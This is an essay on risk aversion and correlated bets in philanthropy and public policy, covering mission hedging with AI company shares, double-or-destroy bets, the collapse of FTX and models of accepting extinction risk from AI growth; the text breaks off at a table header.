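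The economist Philip Trammell illustrated the objection in 2023 with a billionaire who wants 60% of his $1 billion in stocks and 40% in bonds, and who divides the money among 1,000 managers. If 999 of them follow this plan, the last manager should follow it too. She would be wrong to put her $1 million entirely in stocks on the grounds that it is only a thousandth of the fortune. If the others hold too few stocks, she should buy only stocks, and if they hold too many, she should buy only bonds. In either case she needs to know what the others hold and what the total should look like, and she can't learn either from the size of her share.

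Trammell assumes that donors should maximize the expected good they do, so he applies his argument only to the diminishing returns to money, but it applies equally to a concave valuation of total value. If a grant to train engineers succeeds only in countries that stay peaceful and grow, it does good where things are already going well, so an altruist with a concave valuation should discount it, however small it is. The result of a vaccine trial depends much less on how the rest of the world is doing, so the third premise is roughly true in that case.

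### The exception for startups

Trammell agrees that a small donor should be willing to stake everything she owns on a private coin toss at slightly favorable odds. He thinks startups are the most important real opportunity of this kind. Most founders would like to sell nearly all of their company and spread the money across other investments, but buyers would suspect that a founder who sells knows something bad or will stop working hard. Founders therefore have to hold a lot of idiosyncratic risk, and startups have to offer a higher average return to attract them. An altruistic founder gets that higher return and doesn't mind the risk much, as Shulman argued in Sam's case.

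However, startups also tend to rise and fall with the market, and more steeply than large companies do. In Trammell's example, a group of donors would ideally hold 60% stocks and 40% bonds, and startups have twice the systematic risk of stocks. Holding 30% startups and 70% bonds would then carry the same systematic risk as the 60/40 portfolio. Since startups also offer extra expected return for their idiosyncratic risk, the group should hold somewhat more than 30% in them, and everyone without a startup should hold only bonds. So if one altruist is advised to found a company, the others have a reason to invest more cautiously than usual.

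Trammell thinks effective altruists saw the cost of neglecting how their bets rise and fall together in 2022. FTX collapsed in the same year that cryptocurrencies crashed, stock markets fell, and Meta and Asana lost most of their value. Money in safe assets would have been worth more to the movement's causes then. Tomasik's two altruists join different startups so that at least one may succeed. If a recession would ruin both companies, this gives them less protection than his figure of almost 6% suggests.

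### How strong is the correlation?

Readers of Trammell's essay disputed the size of the effect. One critic argued that share prices are only loosely related to the world economy, more loosely still to the economies of poor countries, and hardly at all to some of the best opportunities for giving, such as relief after natural disasters. The evidence is mixed. Research comparing countries has found that those with faster growth did not give shareholders higher returns, but the critic himself noted that this is weak evidence on whether shares and the economy rise and fall together over time. Trammell had conceded that he hadn't settled the central question of how large the correlation is, though he offered to bet that thirty years of terrible returns on shares would leave the world poorer.

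A commenter who worked at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaking organisation, argued that much of what meets the needs of the rural poor comes from their own farming, their governments and foreign aid, none of which changes much with a year's share prices. Over decades, these sources of support probably do rise and fall with share prices. But a fund that earns 7% a year and spends 7% a year will have spent about three quarters of its present money within twenty years, so the long-run correlation matters only for the remaining quarter.

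The same commenter reported an Open Philanthropy estimate of how fast returns diminish for GiveWell's top charities. When annual spending rises by 10%, an extra dollar does about 3.8% less good. This corresponds to a relative risk aversion of 0.38, well below the 1 implied by logarithmic utility. The estimate holds other people's spending fixed, which may make it too low, but the commenter doubted that correcting for this would raise it above 1.

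These disagreements greatly affect the result. If two states are equally likely, a small bet that wins in the good state and loses in the bad one is worth taking when the ratio of gain to loss exceeds (W in the good state / W in the bad state)^γ, where γ is relative risk aversion.

| Other donors' funds in the good and bad states | γ = 0.38 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 and 90 | 1.08 | 1.22 | 1.49 |
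| 150 and 50 | 1.52 | 3 | 9 |

The first row is probably closer to a global health donor's position, since many governments and other donors also contribute. With γ at 0.38, she can be nearly risk-neutral even about investments that follow the market. The second row fits a cause that relies on a few technology fortunes. A small donor to such a cause should be far more cautious about owning technology shares. A later section covers the donor whose fortune dominates the cause.

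### The Arrow–Lind theorem

Economists have had a similar dispute about governments. In 1970 Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind proved that, under certain conditions, a government can judge a risky public project by its expected net benefit alone. *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* quotes a passage from their article that attributes this result to spreading each project's risk over many people, not to the government's owning many projects. Samuelson made the same distinction between insuring more ships and taking on more owners.

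The proof depends on each taxpayer's share of the project shrinking as the population grows. With n equal taxpayers, the standard deviation of each person's share is 1/n of the project's, so each person's Arrow–Pratt premium is proportional to 1/n². The sum of the n premiums is therefore proportional to 1/n, which approaches zero as the population grows.

For example, suppose a project's return has a standard deviation of $1 billion and 100 million taxpayers share it, each with an income of about $50,000 and a relative risk aversion of 2. Each taxpayer's share has a standard deviation of $10. She would pay a fifth of a cent to avoid that risk, and together they would pay only $200,000. Now suppose the project does well exactly when the economy does, and that everyone's income has a standard deviation of $1,000. The covariance term then adds a cost of about 40 cents per taxpayer, or $40 million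 in all. If twice as many people shared the project, the $200,000 would halve but the $40 million would not change.

Arrow and Lind stated that a project's returns must be independent of the rest of national income. Baumstark and Gollier (2014), in *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, argue that many people have overlooked this condition. In their view, a misreading of the theorem led governments to treat risky projects as safe, which helped expand the public sector in several Western countries.

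This mistake may cause large losses. Gollier (2025), in *The Welfare Cost of Ignoring the Beta*, reports that France is the only country that requires officials to adjust the discount rate on public projects for systematic risk. The French short-term rate is 1.2% for a project unrelated to the economy and 3.2% for one whose benefits move in proportion to total consumption. Elsewhere, officials tend to undervalue projects that help most in bad times, such as earthquake-resistant buildings and extra hospital capacity for pandemics, and to overvalue those that help most in good times, such as more roads and power stations. In Gollier's model, the loss is equivalent to about 15% of global wealth if everyone discounts all projects at the average cost of capital. It reaches 45% if they use the interest rate on safe assets and fund only 60% of the projects that pass the test. Both figures depend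 on the model's assumption of rare economic disasters, and the larger one also reflects the rationing of funds, so they are better evidence that the loss is large than of its exact size.

Independence can fail even when a project's returns are unrelated to the economy. Foldes and Rees (1977) point out in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* that governments usually tax a project's benefits or spend part of the proceeds. A person's share then depends on her income or on how much she gains from public spending, and these also determine how well off she would be without the project. They conclude that the theorem applies only in very restricted circumstances.

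Foldes and Rees also list projects whose risk per person doesn't shrink as the population grows. An electricity grid has to grow with the population. Some projects benefit only a small group, who then bear all the risk. And each person gets the whole benefit of a public good, such as clean air, so a larger population increases what is at stake.

### Many small bets under one rule

Donors can create systematic risk by all making the same bet, even one unrelated to the economy. Suppose a cause has $100 million, the good it does grows with the logarithm of the total, and 5,000 donors can each risk $10,000 of that money to win $12,000 at even odds. If each bet depends on a separate coin flip, the donors will almost certainly gain about $5 million between them. If one flip settles all the bets, the cause will end up with either $50 million or $160 million, which is as bad as losing $10.6 million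 for certain. A donor who considers only her own $10,000 and assumes the rest is safe will see an excellent bet in both cases.

Her mistake is about W, which depends on the other donors' bets. If the other 4,999 are betting on the same coin, W is already high when she wins and low when she loses, so by the covariance formula she should refuse unless she could win more than about $32,000. The best total bet is about $8.3 million, so only about 833 of the donors should take part. If they can't agree on who, each of the 5,000 could stake a sixth of her $10,000. That is also the only sensible policy for donors who know that everyone will follow the same rule.

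Altruists often share uncertainty in this way. Donors who rely on the same charity evaluator will all be wrong if it has misread a study, and the value of every grant to protect insects depends on whether insects can suffer. One donor may fund research and another a campaign, but both bets can fail because of the same fact.

A shared bet can still be small. Suppose 10,000 donors all choose the grant with a 1-in-10 chance of saving thirty people, and one unknown fact determines whether the grants all succeed or all fail. Together they have a 10% chance of saving 300,000 people. In a world worth eight billion lives, an altruist with a relative risk aversion of 2 would value this at about 29,999 certain lives, one fewer than the expected 30,000. The safe grants would save 20,000. The risky grant becomes the worse choice for the group only when there are more than about 148 million donors. Correlation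 among altruists therefore matters at a much smaller scale for the funds of a single cause than for the value of the world.

Copies of an AI model could make that many decisions, though few would have lives at stake. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) warn that if a few companies dominate the market, a few models may in effect make choices that millions of different people used to make. They note that automated systems are often correlated and have already disrupted markets, as in the flash crashes that high-frequency trading can produce.

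Clatterbuck and colleagues also suggest that automation may make risk aversion less reasonable, because it lets the same choice be made many more times. Their example resembles Samuelson's hundred bets, where repetition reduces risk only if each bet has its own coin toss. So the long-run argument supports bolder AI agents only where their successes and failures are independent.

Newer models also choose more consistently from one run to the next. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models to choose between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none, and repeated each choice 50 times. The sure amount at which the model switched had a standard deviation of less than 0.04 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, and about 0.3 for Claude Opus 5. The researchers think this is because newer models increasingly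 just calculate the expected value. People facing such a choice would split, which limits how much they jointly stake, whereas nearly all copies of one of the steadier models would choose the same option.

The models do become more cautious when a bet is visibly large. Mikaelson and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral about an even chance of $5 or $15, but would give up about 8% of the expected value to avoid the risk when the amounts were $5 million and $15 million. Yet if a million copies each take the smaller gamble, and one event decides every gamble, they have jointly taken the larger one without applying that discount. This does little harm if the money belongs to a million separate users, since each bears only a small risk, as in Arrow and Lind's theorem. It matters if the money belongs to one fund, or if the copies' combined trades can move a market on which all the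 users depend.

A single copy can't easily tell how many others face the same choice, but its developer can make a good estimate and change the rule for all of them at once. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), for instance, reports that developers can make models more risk-averse by training them on a written description of the character they should have, without labelled examples. For the developer, the relevant stake is the total across all the copies, just as the billionaire's is the whole $1 billion rather than one manager's share.

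## Mission hedging: having money in the worlds where it does most good

Correlation with the rest of the world can make a small bet better as well as worse. A charity that fights lung cancer can do more with a dollar if smoking increases, which is also when tobacco companies tend to do well. The charity might therefore do more good by owning tobacco shares than by avoiding them.

The economist Brigitte Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, named this strategy mission hedging. Some endowments sell their shares in firms they object to. Others keep their investments separate from their mission and look for the best return at a given risk. Roth Tran argues that both groups overlook the link between a firm's profits and a charity's need for money, and so invest too little in the firms they oppose.

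### Roth Tran's model

In the model, a foundation wants to reduce some harmful activity and divides its endowment among assets. A shock then changes both the level of the activity and the returns on the assets. Finally, the foundation spends all the money it then has on reducing the activity.

The main assumption is that an extra dollar does more good when there is more of the activity. One possible reason is that the damage accelerates. For example, losing the last of its habitat may harm a species more than losing the first part. Another is that the foundation's work may remove a fixed proportion of the problem. If an advertising campaign persuades 1% of smokers to quit, it helps 100,000 people in a country with 10 million smokers and 200,000 in a country with 20 million, at the same cost.

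The foundation's gain from moving a little money from one asset to another follows the covariance formula from the previous section, with the value of an extra dollar in place of u′(W) and the difference between the assets' returns in place of X. The foundation should therefore prefer the asset that pays more when the activity is high, even if its expected return is somewhat lower.

Roth Tran divides the covariance into a systematic and an idiosyncratic part. A charity that trains unemployed people may want to avoid shares that follow the market, because it has the most work to do in a recession. A charity that protects open land may want such shares, if developers build fastest in a boom. For the lung cancer charity, the idiosyncratic part matters more, since a change in smoking rates affects tobacco companies without moving the whole market. Ordinary investors diversify to get rid of this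 kind of risk, but the charity has a reason to take on more of it.

Roth Tran told the American Economic Association that mission hedging is "a specific strategy for specific foundations". A university's mission usually has little to do with the climate, so mission hedging gives the university no reason to hold oil shares.

### How much to hedge

The model shows which way an endowment should shift its investments, but not by how much. Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for altruists, tried to work out the amount in *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing*. Mission-correlated investing is the broader strategy of holding assets that do well when giving is most cost-effective. *Mission correlation, more than just hedging* treats hedging as one version of this strategy. If a donor's money does most good when things are going well, she should hold assets that pay off then,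 which Dickens calls mission leveraging.

Dickens assumes that the value of a dollar rises in proportion to the harmful activity. The donor can buy an ordinary diversified portfolio and a hedge, which has no expected return but tends to rise with the activity. For example, a hedge against climate change could consist of oil shares bought with the proceeds of selling the stock market short. The best amount to put in the hedge, as a share of wealth, is

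ρσ_b / (γσ_h),

where ρ is the correlation between the hedge and the activity, σ_b and σ_h are their volatilities, and γ is the donor's relative risk aversion. With a correlation of 0.9, volatilities of 20% and 18%, and a relative risk aversion of 2, this comes to 50% of her wealth. She would also borrow to hold about 124% in the ordinary portfolio, so the hedge would make up 29% of her investments.

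That is the top of the range Dickens found with plausible inputs. The bottom is 1.7%, and Dickens's own estimate is 5–20%. Hedging raises expected utility by only 0.01% to 0.3%. Donors who can't borrow should mostly not hedge, because they would have to give up too much of the ordinary portfolio's return. A donor with most of her money in a single old holding does better to move it into a diversified portfolio than into a hedge. Dickens considers this last result the most robust.

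### Fast and slow AI progress

Suppose AI progress will be either fast or slow, with equal probability. A donor to AI safety (work to prevent AI from causing catastrophes) thinks a dollar will do 3 units of good in the fast world and 1 in the slow one. A dollar invested in AI stock will become $2 in the fast world and nothing in the slow one, while a dollar in a safe asset will become $1.05 in both.

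- AI stock: ½ × 2 × 3 + ½ × 0 × 1 = 3 units
- Safe asset: ½ × 1.05 × 3 + ½ × 1.05 × 1 = 2.1 units

The stock pays only $1 on average, so the safe asset has the higher expected return. But the stock does more good, and would do so even at a price of $1.40. If we reverse the values, so that a dollar does 1 unit of good in the fast world and 3 in the slow one, the stock is worth only 1 unit and the safe asset is still worth 2.1.

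This donor is risk-neutral about the good she does, and her choice is determined by how much good a dollar does in each world. Suppose instead that she is an REU maximizer who squares probabilities and expects the fast world to be the worse one, so that good done there counts three times as much. This makes the stock even more attractive with the original values. If the values are reversed, the extra weight on the fast world exactly offsets the dollar's greater usefulness in the slow world, and she prefers the safe asset (1.575 units against 1.5) only because it earns 5%.

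In the example, the stock follows AI progress perfectly, and a dollar is three times as useful in one world as in the other. Both assumptions favor the stock, and the next table relaxes them for the risk-neutral donor. The average good done by a dollar is set to 1, so the safe asset is worth 1.05 throughout.

| Good done by a dollar in the fast and slow worlds | Value of the stock, perfect correlation | Value of the stock, correlation of 0.3 |
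|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.15 |
| 1.1 and 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Dickens's estimates for AI are closest to the middle row and the last column. In *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, Dickens (2022) used industry revenues, test scores and forecasts to estimate that the yearly volatility of AI progress is between 4% and 20%. An index of semiconductor shares correlated only 0.17 with progress on standard AI tests, hardly better than the 0.15 for the American stock market. Dickens thought that a carefully chosen hedge might reach a correlation of 0.5 at most, and gave a 70% probability that safety donors should not hedge at the margin.

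The correlations come from data that end in 2021, when few companies worked only on AI. Investors can now buy shares in such companies, so a hedge may follow AI progress more closely than Dickens expected. The assumption that a dollar's value rises in proportion to AI progress is harder to update. Dickens admits having little justification for it, and it largely determines whether a donor belongs in the first row of the table or the second.

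### When safety money does most good

To argue that money does more good in the fast world, Dickens compares safety research to drawing ideas from an urn, with the most promising ones coming out first. If powerful AI is a long way off, someone else will probably draw a crucial idea later, so a donor achieves little by paying for it now. If powerful AI is close, there will be few draws and each one matters more.

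However, a donor may have too little time to use her money. She can't recruit and train researchers in a few months, and money that arrives after a catastrophe is useless. Dickens considers the possibility that AI goes well only if researchers finish a certain amount of safety work first. Faster progress might then leave too little time to finish it, and a dollar would do more good if progress were slow. Dickens also tried a model in which a donor's wealth keeps growing until transformative AI arrives, and found no reasonable inputs that favored hedging over ordinary investment at the margin.

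The lack of time matters less if AI systems can do much of the research, because a donor can rent computing power much faster than she can train people. But everyone else will want computing power in the fast world too, and it may be very expensive.

If other safety donors own AI shares, they will also be rich in the fast world, which could make an extra dollar less valuable there even if safety work is much more needed. Suppose they have $20 billion in the AI stock and $10 billion in the safe asset, with the payouts from the example. They will end up with $50.5 billion in the fast world and $10.5 billion in the slow one. Suppose also that the good their money does grows with the logarithm of the total, and that safety work matters three times as much in the fast world. The value of an extra dollar is then proportional to 3/50.5 ≈ 0.06 in the fast world and 1/10.5 ≈ 0.10 in the slow one.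 A new donor should therefore buy the safe asset.

The donors in this example are right to own some AI stock. If safety work mattered equally in both worlds, they should own none, because the stock has the lower expected return. As it is, they should together hold about $14 billion, so they have $6 billion too much. As in Trammell's example of the thousand managers, a small donor has to know what the others hold to tell whether to buy or sell.

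### How much depends on AI shares

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes how much charitable money now depends on its share price. The company has put 846.8 million shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Its employees have pledged shares to charity, and the company adds up to three shares for each one they give. Together, the fund, the pledges and the matching shares were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share, and $144 billion at the November 23 closing price of $87.64.

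Anthropic's seven founders have also pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83, but the pledges are not legally binding. The company may give the fund another 2% of its stock for every 50% rise in its value, so the fund could grow faster than the share price.

Much of this money will go to causes other than AI safety, and the founders haven't decided who will receive theirs. But even five percent of $144 billion would be $7.2 billion, a lot for the field. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The couple behind it, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, invested early in Anthropic and moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025. An established safety funder and many potential new ones are therefore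 likely to gain or lose money together.

Many of the potential donors seem content with this risk. Lewars reports in *Most donors get risk wrong* that when Anthropic's staff could sell shares in April 2026, they kept so many that buyers couldn't get the amounts they wanted. The shares have since risen a great deal. But Lewars also cites Hendrik Bessembinder's study of about 26,000 American stocks since 1926, which found that most earned less over their lifetimes than short-term government debt.

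A donor who keeps her Anthropic shares as a hedge against fast AI progress has a poor hedge, because the shares could fall during fast progress if a rival builds the best systems. On November 23 they lost 1.4% while the technology-heavy Nasdaq index gained about 6%. One day proves little about the long-run correlation, but it illustrates how far one company's shares can diverge from those of its industry. A basket of AI shares would be a better hedge, and Dickens's result about old holdings suggests that these donors should diversify before they consider hedging.

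Most of them can't do so yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November for some of theirs. If AI progresses very fast in the meantime, the shares may rise before anyone can spend the money on safety.

### Profiting from harm

Some donors find it wrong to profit from something they are trying to prevent. Roth Tran's extended model allows for this distaste and for the donations a foundation may lose when supporters learn what it owns. A donor who cares only about total value should ignore the distaste but count the lost donations. She should also consider how the shares might affect her judgment. A funder that relies on Anthropic's share price has a financial reason not to support the company's critics or regulation that would reduce its profits. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake to avoid profiting personally,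 but a nonprofit that holds such a stake still has more to spend when the share price is high.

A more serious worry is that the investment helps the company do harm. Someone who buys existing shares pays the previous owner, not the company, but her demand may raise the price and make it cheaper for the company to raise money. Roth Tran finds the evidence on this mixed. Researchers still disagree about whether the boycott of firms in apartheid South Africa affected share prices. In a calibrated model by Heinkel and colleagues, investors who shun a polluting firm must account for at least 20% of all investment in it before it switches to cleaner technology. For Anthropic, 20% would be about $300 billion.

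This shows that one donor's purchase will probably have little effect, but the benefit of hedging is also tiny in Dickens's model, so even a slight acceleration of dangerous AI could cancel it. The risk is greater for donors who buy newly issued shares, as early investors do, because their money goes directly to the company. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling such shares at its public offering.

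Some investors have hoped to make AI companies safer. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who invested in Anthropic and DeepMind, told Semafor that he had wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*). By the time of the interview, he thought the plan had failed. Investing for influence is a separate strategy from mission hedging, which can work even if the investor has no influence.

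### Returns already in the price

Investors already expect a lot from AI, so a donor can't assume that AI shares will beat the market just because AI will be important. Mission hedging can work even if they don't. In the example, the AI stock is the better choice even though it earns less on average than the safe asset. But the shares must still rise when progress is fast. If investors have already fully priced in fast progress, the shares won't rise when it comes, and the donor will have no extra money when she needs it.

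Dickens therefore distinguishes mission hedging from buying AI shares for profit in the belief that the market underestimates AI. How much AI shares would have to beat the stock market by depends on the alternative investment. With a low correlation of 0.2 and 10% volatility in AI progress, they need to beat it by only 1 percentage point a year to be better at the margin than a global mix of stocks and bonds. They would need to beat it by 10 points a year to be better than the portfolio Dickens prefers, which concentrates on types of shares that have earned more in the past.

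## When the bet is as large as the world

Mission hedging changes how much money a donor will have in each possible world, but it has almost no effect on which world she ends up in. A few choices do affect which world comes about, such as pressing a button that will either double the value of civilization's future or destroy it. This is the simplest civilization-scale bet, a choice whose possible outcomes differ by an amount comparable to the whole value of that future.

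Let W be the value of the world if nobody presses the button, and suppose for simplicity that nearly all of it lies in the future. Pressing the button adds X = W if it works and X = −W if it fails. If W is 40, she gains or loses 40, and if W is 160, she gains or loses 160. So X is as large as W, its size depends on W, and the act multiplies the value of the world by two or by zero instead of adding a fixed amount. This is why the second, third and fourth premises of the smallness argument all fail. A failure also cancels the future benefits of everyone else's work, however well it was going.

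Greater uncertainty about W doesn't help, because it also makes the bet larger. If 40 and 160 are equally likely, W has a standard deviation of 60, but at even odds X has one of about 117. For the REU maximizer who squares probabilities, the uncertainty makes no difference. She values a gamble at the average of the worse of two independent draws. If the button works with probability p, both draws succeed with probability p², and the worse one is then twice what it would have been without the button. Otherwise the worse draw is zero. She should therefore press the button only if 2p² is more than 1, which means p must be above 70.7%, whatever the distribution of W. She needed only 22 lives' worth of background uncertainty to prefer the donor's risky grant.

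### Double or destroy

An altruist with a concave valuation of total value also needs better odds to accept a bet than a risk-neutral one does. We count the present value of the world as 1.

- If she is risk-neutral, she presses the button when 2p > 1, so she needs a 50% chance of success.
- If u is the square root, she needs p × √2 > 1, which means at least 70.7%.
- If u is the logarithm and a thousandth of the value survives a failure, she needs p × ln 2 + (1 − p) × ln 0.001 > 0, which means at least 90.9%.

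Tyler Cowen described to Sam Bankman-Fried a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of destroying it. For someone who thinks value grows with the square root of how much there is, playing one round is as bad as losing 48% of everything for certain.

The Arrow–Pratt formula works well for grants but is unreliable here. At a 65% chance of success, the expected value is 1.3 worlds. For square-root utility, the formula gives a risk premium of about 0.23. By that estimate, the bet is worth about 1.07 worlds and she should accept it. The true premium is twice as large, so the bet is worth only about 0.85 worlds and she should refuse. The formula uses only the slope and curvature of u at the present total, but the value of this bet also depends on the shape of u all the way down to zero.

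The logarithm needs a surviving remnant, or floor, because it falls without limit as its argument approaches zero. If failure left nothing, no prize could justify a bet with less than a 100% chance of success. A worse problem is that every real option, including leaving the button alone, carries some chance of extinction. Without a floor, every option has an expected logarithm of minus infinity, so the altruist can't rank them.

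With a floor, the odds she needs equal the number of halvings it takes to bring the world's value down to the floor. A floor at a thousandth of that value is about ten halvings away, so she needs odds of about ten to one. A floor at a millionth is about twenty halvings away, so she needs about twenty to one. The table gives the lowest acceptable chance of success for several valuations and floors.

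| Valuation of total value | Nothing survives | A millionth survives | A thousandth survives | A tenth survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 50% | 50% | 50% | 47.4% |
| Square root | 70.7% | 70.7% | 70.0% | 62.3% |
| Logarithm | never | 95.2% | 90.9% | 76.9% |
| Relative risk aversion of 2 | never | 99.99995% | 99.95% | 94.7% |

The floor hardly matters in the first two rows, but in the last row it almost entirely determines the acceptable chance of destruction, and a bigger prize raises that chance only a little. If a thousandth survives, someone with a relative risk aversion of 2 accepts at most a 0.05% chance of destruction for a doubled future, and at most 0.1% for an infinitely good one.

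It is hard to say how high the floor should be. One candidate is the value of everything that has already happened. If roughly 100 billion people have lived so far and 100 trillion would otherwise live later, the past might be worth about a thousandth of the future. But then whether to press the button depends partly on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, and Derek Parfit thought Egyptology couldn't be relevant to decisions about future people. Another candidate is value outside Earth, discussed in the section on larger universes. An altruist who uses the logarithm has to take a view on such questions, because lowering the floor from a tenth to a millionth cuts the risk she will accept from 23% to 5%.

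### A donor who outgrows a cause

Bankman-Fried applied similar reasoning to money. In a Twitter thread in December 2020, he imagined having $100,000 and being offered a one-time bet with a 10% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. A person with a logarithmic utility function would stake about $10,000. Bankman-Fried wrote that he would stake more like $50,000, because his utility was "closer to linear".

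His figure doesn't quite fit his description. Someone with linear utility would stake all $100,000. Staking half corresponds to a relative risk aversion of about 0.76, which is closer to logarithmic utility than to linear utility. He seems to have been bolder in conversation. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, testified at his trial in 2023 that he had said he would accept a coin flip that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made it more than twice as good.

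Near-linear utility is reasonable for a donor with $100,000, because her money is tiny compared with the funding of any large cause. It becomes less reasonable as her fortune grows. Suppose other donors will give $10 billion to her causes, the good done grows with the logarithm of total funding, and she can stake her whole fortune on an independent double-or-nothing bet.

| Her fortune | Chance of winning she needs |
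|---|---|
| $10 million | 50.0% |
| $1 billion | 52.3% |
| $10 billion | 63.1% |
| $30 billion | 71.2% |

With a 51% chance of winning, she should take the bet only while she has less than about $400 million. Her bet is still independent of the other donors' money and still adds to it. The only condition that fails is smallness, and the bet is too large only relative to the causes' funding. She may still be risk-neutral about the lives her money saves.

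Bankman-Fried's fortune passed that point. Investors valued FTX at $32 billion in January 2022. Its charitable arm, the Future Fund, said the next month that it hoped to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. It had committed more than $160 million by September. In November FTX went bankrupt and the fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its grants.

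The model of a donor who stakes her own fortune leaves out much of the harm from FTX's collapse. FTX had used billions of dollars of its customers' money, for which a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, so the losses fell on people who hadn't agreed to any bet. The scandal also damaged the movement he had meant to fund. A donor considering a double-or-nothing bet has to check whether the bad outcome could be far worse than nothing, as it was for him.

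### Why catastrophes can't be judged one at a time

A government's projects to protect its citizens against disasters can also be too large for the smallness argument to apply. Officials usually test each project separately and fund it if its benefit exceeds its cost. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2015) shows that this method fails when the projects are large enough to change total consumption.

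In their simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly occur at a later date unless society prevents them, and each will halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and later. Welfare is the sum of −1/consumption at the two dates, which corresponds to a relative risk aversion of 2.

| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
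| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Each project passes the test on its own, because society would give up as much as 40% of consumption to prevent one catastrophe. But society should fund only one. After paying for the first, people are poorer now, so a further sacrifice is more painful, and they will be richer later, so the second catastrophe is less terrible. The second project is then worth only 33% of what they have left, and it costs 35%. In the smallness argument's terms, each project is part of the other's W and is too big for officials to ignore.

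Martin and Pindyck extend this to any number of catastrophes that strike at random and may recur. Let η be relative risk aversion, which they assume is above 1. Let wᵢ be the largest share of consumption that society would give up for ever to prevent catastrophe i, and let τᵢ be the share that prevention actually costs. They convert both into proportional changes in utility:

Bᵢ = (1 − wᵢ)^(1−η) − 1 and Kᵢ = (1 − τᵢ)^(1−η) − 1.

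The best set of projects is the one with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the Bᵢ) / (the product of the (1 + Kᵢ)).

The benefits of preventing catastrophes add, while the costs multiply. If society will certainly prevent the first catastrophe, the second is worth preventing only when its benefit-cost ratio, B₂/K₂, is above 1 + B₁. The usual test requires only a ratio above 1.

Officials can miss the best plan even if they start with the most valuable project. Suppose one catastrophe has B = 1 and K = 0.5, and two others each have B = 0.6 and K = 0.25. If officials can prevent only one, it should be the first, which scores 2/1.5 = 1.33. Preventing all three scores 1.37, but preventing only the second and third scores 1.41.

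Enough individually small projects can cause the same trouble. Martin and Pindyck imagine a long list of identical catastrophes. Society would give up 2% of consumption to prevent each one, and doing so would cost 1.5%. If relative risk aversion is 2, society should prevent 17 of them and then stop. If it is 4, with the same willingness to pay and cost for each, society should stop after six.

A logarithmic valuation is an exception that lets officials judge each project separately. In the model, each catastrophe and each tax multiplies consumption by some fraction, and the logarithm turns these products into sums. Someone with this valuation may therefore be extremely cautious about ruin without needing to consider several smaller disasters together.

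Martin and Pindyck also apply the formula to seven real threats, using figures they stress are rough. With a relative risk aversion of 2, society should prevent a pandemic, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With 4, it should prevent a pandemic, nuclear terrorism, floods and the climate catastrophe, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. The climate catastrophe is included at 4 because it is unlikely but very severe, and higher risk aversion gives more weight to severe losses. These results are better evidence that the choice is sensitive to risk aversion than that society should neglect any particular threat.

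The model doesn't cover extinction. A catastrophe that removed all consumption would have a utility of minus infinity, so Martin and Pindyck have to assume that the very worst losses are rare enough for expected utility to be finite. An economist who wants to study extinction has to give it a finite value.

### Faster growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, does so by setting the utility of being dead at zero and adding a constant to the utility of consumption, so that being alive is worth something. In the first of the paper's two models, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how long to use it, and survivors then keep the living standard they have reached. (Jones describes the risk figures as made up, and uses them only to show how the trade-off works.)

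The best stopping point depends on the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans act as if a year of life is worth about $250,000, and they consume about $40,000 a year, so the ratio is about 6. One more year of AI means losing 1% of that value but consuming 10% more. The extra year is worthwhile while 0.01 times the ratio is less than 0.10, so society should stop when the ratio reaches 10.

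As people grow richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the ratio rises. How fast it rises depends on relative risk aversion, γ. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the ratio increases only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, for the ratio to rise from 6 to 10. With γ = 2, the ratio is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to its present level, and it reaches 10 when consumption has grown by only 57%.

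| γ | Years of AI growth | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should stop when the ratio reaches 5. Americans are already past that point, so they should not use the AI at all, for any of the three values of γ. But by the same formula, with γ at 2, a country with half of American consumption should use the AI for about five years and accept a 10% risk of extinction. A world that shares one AI can't follow both policies.

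In Jones's second model, the risk comes all at once, and AI may also lengthen lives. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the largest chance of extinction that is worth accepting for each of three possible benefits.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, and half as many deaths each year |
|---|---|---|---|
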